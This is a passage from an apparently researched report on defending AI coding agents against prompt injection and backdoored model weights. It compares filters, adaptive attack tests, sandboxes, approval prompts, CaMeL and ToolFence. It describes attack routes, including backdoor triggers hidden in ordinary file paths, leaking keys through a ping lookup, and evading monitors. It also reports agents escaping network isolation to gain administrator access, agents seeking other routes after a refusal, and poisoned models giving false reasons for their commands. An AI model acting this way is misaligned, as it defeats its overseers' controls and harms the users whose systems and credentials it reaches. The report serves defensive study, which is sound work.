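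For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. None of the tests above is large enough to show a rate that low. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had the best record of the fifteen, flagging none of the 1,872 harmless results in Liu's two agent benchmarks. Its true rate could still be as high as about 0.16%, which would mean 160 false alarms in this example.

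### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can also train the agent's own model to resist prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes this training for Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google fine-tuned the model on realistic injections generated by an automated attacker, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. The training adds no separate filter that would slow the agent down.

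Developers' own results have improved quickly. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, for resistance to prompt injection, and The Decoder reports the figures from the system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was:

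| Model | Attack success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |

Anthropic has since upgraded Mythos and Fable, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate below 1% against Google's recent Gemini models for attacks taken from Gray Swan's public competition.

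A rate like this means little without the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat cites the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but with only 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2%.

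A model that resists attacks through one channel may not resist them through another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 resisted fake user messages far better than poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli note that no model provider guarantees resistance by contract, and that any update could change how well a model resists. A company that relies on the model alone should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

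### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most of the evaluations above use fixed attacks, which are texts written in advance, and measure how often those texts work. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence, tries a text, observes the outcome and revises it, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do. The test measures how often an attacker finds at least one text that works within a given number of attempts.

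In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how far apart the two measures can be. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using automated searches and a competition with over 500 people. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against adaptive attackers, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them:

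- Two defences that add markers or reminders to the prompt went from rates as low as 1% to over 95%.
- One model trained to resist injections went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four filters had rates above 90%, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, who could use a lot of computing power. The automated attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which is reasonable because many real attackers will reuse attacks they find online.

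Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. They built 100 scenarios in which a tool result could contain planted text, and counted an attack as successful if the model made a particular tool call that had nothing to do with the user's request. Sixteen cooperating AI agents searched for a text that worked, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. With the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, the models resisted in the following shares of scenarios:

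| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Even the most resistant model failed in a third of the scenarios, which confirms that good results on fixed attacks do not show that a model is safe. The picture is still less bleak than it was in 2025. Attackers built on weaker models almost never got past Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so training can make attacks much harder. The three models at the bottom of the table have open weights, and people who build agents on them get almost none of this protection.

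The test may overstate the danger. The planted requests were mostly harmless, such as recording a set of health readings, and a model might be less likely to follow a request to send money. Google also switched off the separate defences that normally surround Gemini. The test attacker received a detailed score for each attempt, whereas a real attacker may not even learn whether the victim's agent read the text. Real attackers can make up for this by practising on their own copy of the agent, which is easiest with open models.

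Rules enforced outside the model may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that one such system, Progent, cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to defeat Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but one handwritten attack is a much weaker test than a search by sixteen agents.

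### An ordinary trigger gives a filter nothing to find

These defences do little against a poisoned model whose trigger is ordinary text. The trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues was a file path with a company's name in it. The path contains no instruction, so even a perfect injection detector would correctly let it through. The command comes from the model's weights, which input filters don't inspect. Many harnesses also check only what tools return, so they would miss the path if it came from the user's own request.

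A defender who somehow learned the trigger could block it only by also blocking every task that involves that company's files. Pinning and signatures don't help either, because the trigger can work without changing any tool definition.

Injection-resistant training teaches a model not to obey instructions from the wrong source, but a file path that triggers a backdoor is not an instruction. A model could therefore resist every prompt injection in a benchmark and still run the attacker's command when the path appears. If the model is a downloaded checkpoint, the attacker may also have done the last round of training and kept the model's resistance to injection so that it would look trustworthy.

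Filters can still catch some poisoned models' triggers. A filter might flag a rare string of characters, and a classifier might recognise the readable instruction that some backdoors make the model obey when it is placed between trigger words. But when the trigger is an ordinary file path, the first abnormal text is the tool call that the model writes, which an input filter doesn't check.

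## Do limits on permissions and data flow hold when the model itself is poisoned?

A check outside the model can stop a backdoor's tool call before it runs, even if no filter detected the trigger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares this with how an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system checks each request to open a file or a connection against a policy and refuses what the policy forbids, without trying to work out whether the program is malicious. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. It works only if every request has to pass through it and the untrusted program cannot alter it.

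The paper makes no assumption about how the model behaves and does not rule out a backdoor in its weights. But several better-tested defences need a sound model somewhere in their design.

### Sandboxes, network rules and credentials

A sandbox's limits on files and network access do not depend on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that even a completely backdoored model cannot send a secret over a network path that does not exist, or delete a file that it can only read. The paper also cites an experiment in which sandboxing stopped AgentWorm, an attack that spreads between agents through messages and alters their saved settings. AgentWorm does not use poisoned weights, but the sandbox would block the same actions from a poisoned model.

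Many harnesses also use allow-lists of permitted commands or destinations, and block everything else or ask for approval. These lists are weak when a permitted item can do more than its name suggests. Claude Code once asked for approval before running many network commands, but ran `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden instruction in a code file made the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs.

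Network rules can fail in the same way. In an incident that affected OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents under internal evaluation had no direct route to the internet but could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to make outside requests and to communicate between runs that should have been separate. According to the position paper, they then compromised Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The backdoors in published experiments mostly issue fixed commands and would not find such a gap, but a capable poisoned model might search for one.

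Credentials can be narrow and short-lived. A token that lets the agent read one code repository for an hour is much less useful to a thief than a permanent key to the whole account. The key that someone used to publish the altered version of Cline still worked eight days after the company tried to revoke it, whereas a one-hour token would have expired. A separate program, called a broker, can also keep the key out of the model's reach by holding it and making approved requests for the agent. These practices are long established, but there seem to be no controlled measurements of how much harm they prevent in agents.

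*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, and the protection depends on the sandbox being set up correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration.

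### An attempt to steal a credentials file

Suppose a poisoned coding agent on a developer's machine reads a file that contains its trigger. It then issues a command that reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to the attacker, much like the payload that Zhan and colleagues planted. The table is an analysis of this case under different limits, not the result of an experiment.

| Set-up | The theft | Harm that remains |
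|---|---|---|
| Full user rights | Succeeds | Anything the developer could do on the machine |
| No access to the file, open network | Fails when the command tries to read the file | Leaked source code, a downloaded malicious program, deleted project files |
| File readable, only approved addresses reachable | Fails when the command tries to send the data, unless an approved service passes it on | Misuse of the credentials on approved services, deleted project files |
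| Both limits | Fails | Deleted project files and subtly bad code |

Blocking access to one file protects only that file. A project folder often contains other passwords. With an open network, the agent could also still fetch and run a program, as in the attack by Hu and colleagues. That program would run inside the same sandbox, so it couldn't read the credentials file, but the attacker could use it to explore everything else in the sandbox.

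A network allowlist stops Hu and colleagues' payload completely if the attacker's address is not on it. It is less reliable against data theft, because a coding agent usually needs to reach a site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The worm Shai-Hulud 2.0 sent out stolen credentials through public GitHub repositories in November 2025, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Permitting only the company's own repositories would be safer than permitting the whole site.

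With both limits in place, the agent can still change the project's code, which is its job. It could leave out a check on who may see a customer's records, or weaken a password test. The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote flawed code of this kind after their trigger. The sandbox around the agent does not protect against such a flaw, because it takes effect later, when the company runs the code on its own servers with real customer data and an open network. A malicious line in a build script can also take effect outside the sandbox, because the developer may run the script with full rights soon after the agent writes it.

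Backups can undo a deletion, and running builds in their own sandbox limits what a planted script can do. Only testing and code review can catch a subtle flaw, and both can miss it.

### What people catch when an agent asks permission

Many harnesses ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But according to Hyrax's account of a controlled study by Anthropic, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), which does suggest carelessness. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

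A classifier that judged the same commands stopped 937 (89%) of them. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it used the comparison to justify making the automatic review the default on most of its plans. Even so, the fall over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only 3 read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files.

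Better approval requests help people judge an agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an innocent-sounding name, which it had filled with the raw invoices several steps earlier. The volunteers were in four groups, and each group saw a different amount of information.

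| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They also had much more reason to be alert than a developer who has approved sixty harmless commands that day, because half of what they saw was unsafe.

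The harness, not the model, must supply the facts in the approval request. A poisoned model could describe its malicious command as a routine check, and an interface that repeated this description would help the attacker. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) notes that approval controls only the effects that require it. If the harness requires approval for sending email but not for running a script, the person never gets to review a payload that uses a script. Refusing once may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal.

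### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, restricts how data from outside can influence an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of some meeting notes to a colleague:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It does not see the notes.
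2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program says to fetch the notes, have them summarised and email the summary.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never reads.
4. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes cannot make it send anything.
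5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against security rules.

The rules use labels that the interpreter attaches to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that one label records where a value came from and another records who may read it. If the interpreter combines values x and y into z, the labels combine as well:

- sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
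- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A summary of two documents therefore carries the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both may receive it. A rule can then block an email if its recipient is not a permitted reader.

CaMeL's fixed plan prevents outside text from adding a step, although the text can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes. Its rules on data flow cover cases where a correct step uses the wrong data, such as a permitted email with a private file attached.

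### What CaMeL achieves and costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* summarises the original results for CaMeL. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives a completion rate of 67%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

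In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design on newer models. They adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several others, and ran 949 attacks for each model and configuration. They used only the fixed plan, without rules on data flow.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
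| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from a tool result into its instructions to another, whose planner then treated the text as a request from its user. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, closes this gap by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels.

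On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which had resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The case for using CaMeL with these two models therefore depends on the threat from attackers who adapt, which this fixed set of attacks did not test. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive tests suggest that the threat is serious.

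Some tasks do not fit a plan made in advance. Like a programmer, a coding agent tracking down an unknown fault decides what to do next after reading the code. CaMeL also does not defend against attacks that aim only to change the model's text output, such as a document that leads to a misleading summary. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways to leak information indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error.

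### Permissions written for each task

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the usual agent loop and checks each tool call as the agent makes it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker's message then tells the agent to pay the same amount to another account. A check on the tool's name would miss this, because both payments use the same tool.

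ToolFence has a language model turn the user's request into permissions before any outside content can influence them. The permissions state which tool the agent may use, where each input must come from and how often the agent may act. A monitor written in ordinary code then checks every tool call against them. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the monitor allows one payment to the account on the bill and blocks a repeat payment or a payment to a different account. If the agent needs a step that the permissions do not cover, a separate model reviews that step and can add a narrow permission.

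On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to 0% and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 2.0 percentage points. In a timed subset of tasks, its overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL. Li and colleagues also tested it on poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and attacks that unfold over many steps.

These are the developers' own tests, and nobody has yet reported testing ToolFence against an attacker who adapts to it. A similar system, Progent, had much larger drawbacks in the small independent test that also tried an adaptive attack. Progent reduced task success under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. That test used a weak model with 7 billion weights, both as the agent and to write the permissions, which probably made the drop in task success larger.

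### The same limits with a poisoned planner

Most of these evaluations assume that the attacker cannot change the model. Li and colleagues exclude changes to the base model, and the re-test of Progent assumes that the attacker does not control the weights. Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked only through tool results. The right-hand column below is therefore based on analysis rather than tests.

| Limit | Sound model, hostile server | Poisoned planner |
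|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network rules | Hold for the agent, but not for a server that runs outside the sandbox | Hold |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit what a misled agent can do | Limit what the payload can do |
| Human confirmation | Depends on the person noticing | The same, and the model may supply a false reason |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Holds against hostile results, but the planner reads tool descriptions | Fails if the trigger is in the user's request |
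| CaMeL's data-flow rules | Hold | Hold, unless a rule trusts values that the planner wrote |
| ToolFence's monitor | Holds if the tool definitions it relies on are sound | Holds if a clean model writes and reviews the permissions |

CaMeL's protection against a poisoned model depends largely on how the trigger arrives. If the trigger is a rare string on a web page, it never reaches the planner. It might reach the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can only return corrupted data. CaMeL would then block the malicious call, although it was not designed to defend against poisoned models.

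If the trigger is a file path in the user's own request, the planner reads it and can write the attacker's command into the plan. The interpreter will then carry out that plan like any other. Outside text still cannot change the plan, but that guarantee doesn't help when the planner is already corrupted.

The rules on data flow are more robust because the interpreter enforces them no matter who wrote the plan. A rule that private files may be sent only to named colleagues would stop the theft of the credentials file. A rule that accepts any address "from the user" might not stop it if the planner writes the attacker's address into the plan and the interpreter treats everything in the plan as coming from the user. A rule about private data also wouldn't stop a command that downloads and runs a script, because that command sends nothing private. Blocking that command would require a separate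 rule on which programs the agent may run.

A hostile server can also influence a planner that isn't poisoned. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat the tool descriptions that the planner reads as trusted, but in MCP the server writes them. Someone therefore needs to check the descriptions before CaMeL's planner reads them, or a poisoned one could affect the plan.

ToolFence uses a model to act as the agent, to write permissions and to review missing ones. If only the agent is poisoned, the monitor checks its payload against permissions written by a clean model and should refuse it. If one poisoned checkpoint fills all three roles, a trigger in the user's request also reaches the model when it writes the permissions. A backdoor that has learned only a fixed command might have no effect there. But Hu and colleagues used declarations that taught a rule as fact, and a model that has learned that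 a certain folder requires a certain set-up script could well grant permission to run it. Using a different developer's model to write the permissions would reduce this risk at little cost.

### What official guidance recommends

The US National Security Agency published security guidance for MCP in May 2026. According to Kale, the agency warned that companies were adopting the protocol faster than its security model could support. OWASP noted in its 2025 guidance, according to the *Adaptive Evaluation* paper, that a model used to screen for prompt injection is also vulnerable to it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* is more detailed and lists specific controls for sensitive deployments.

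Recommendations are not evidence that a measure works, and the evidence for these is uneven.

| Recommendation | Source | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person refuse a tool call | MCP specification | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Show the inputs of the call | MCP specification | Approval of unsafe actions fell from 55.0% to 43.3% |
| Check every call with fixed rules outside the model | *Compositional Threat Analysis* | Large reductions in prompt injection, at varying cost |
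| Sandbox the agent | *Compositional Threat Analysis* | Fewer permission prompts, and one worm contained |
| Keep access to secrets apart from access to the network | *Compositional Threat Analysis* | No controlled test |

The best-supported official advice concerns human confirmation, but measurements show that confirmation by itself is weak protection. The controls that should hold best against a poisoned model have had the least direct testing. The closest experiment may be Progent's test against AgentPoison, but that attack puts its backdoor in the agent's memory, not the model's weights.

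Syros and colleagues recommend sandboxing and least privilege against the backdoors they built, but they did not measure how much harm either would prevent. They ran all their compromised agents in sandboxes to protect their own machines.
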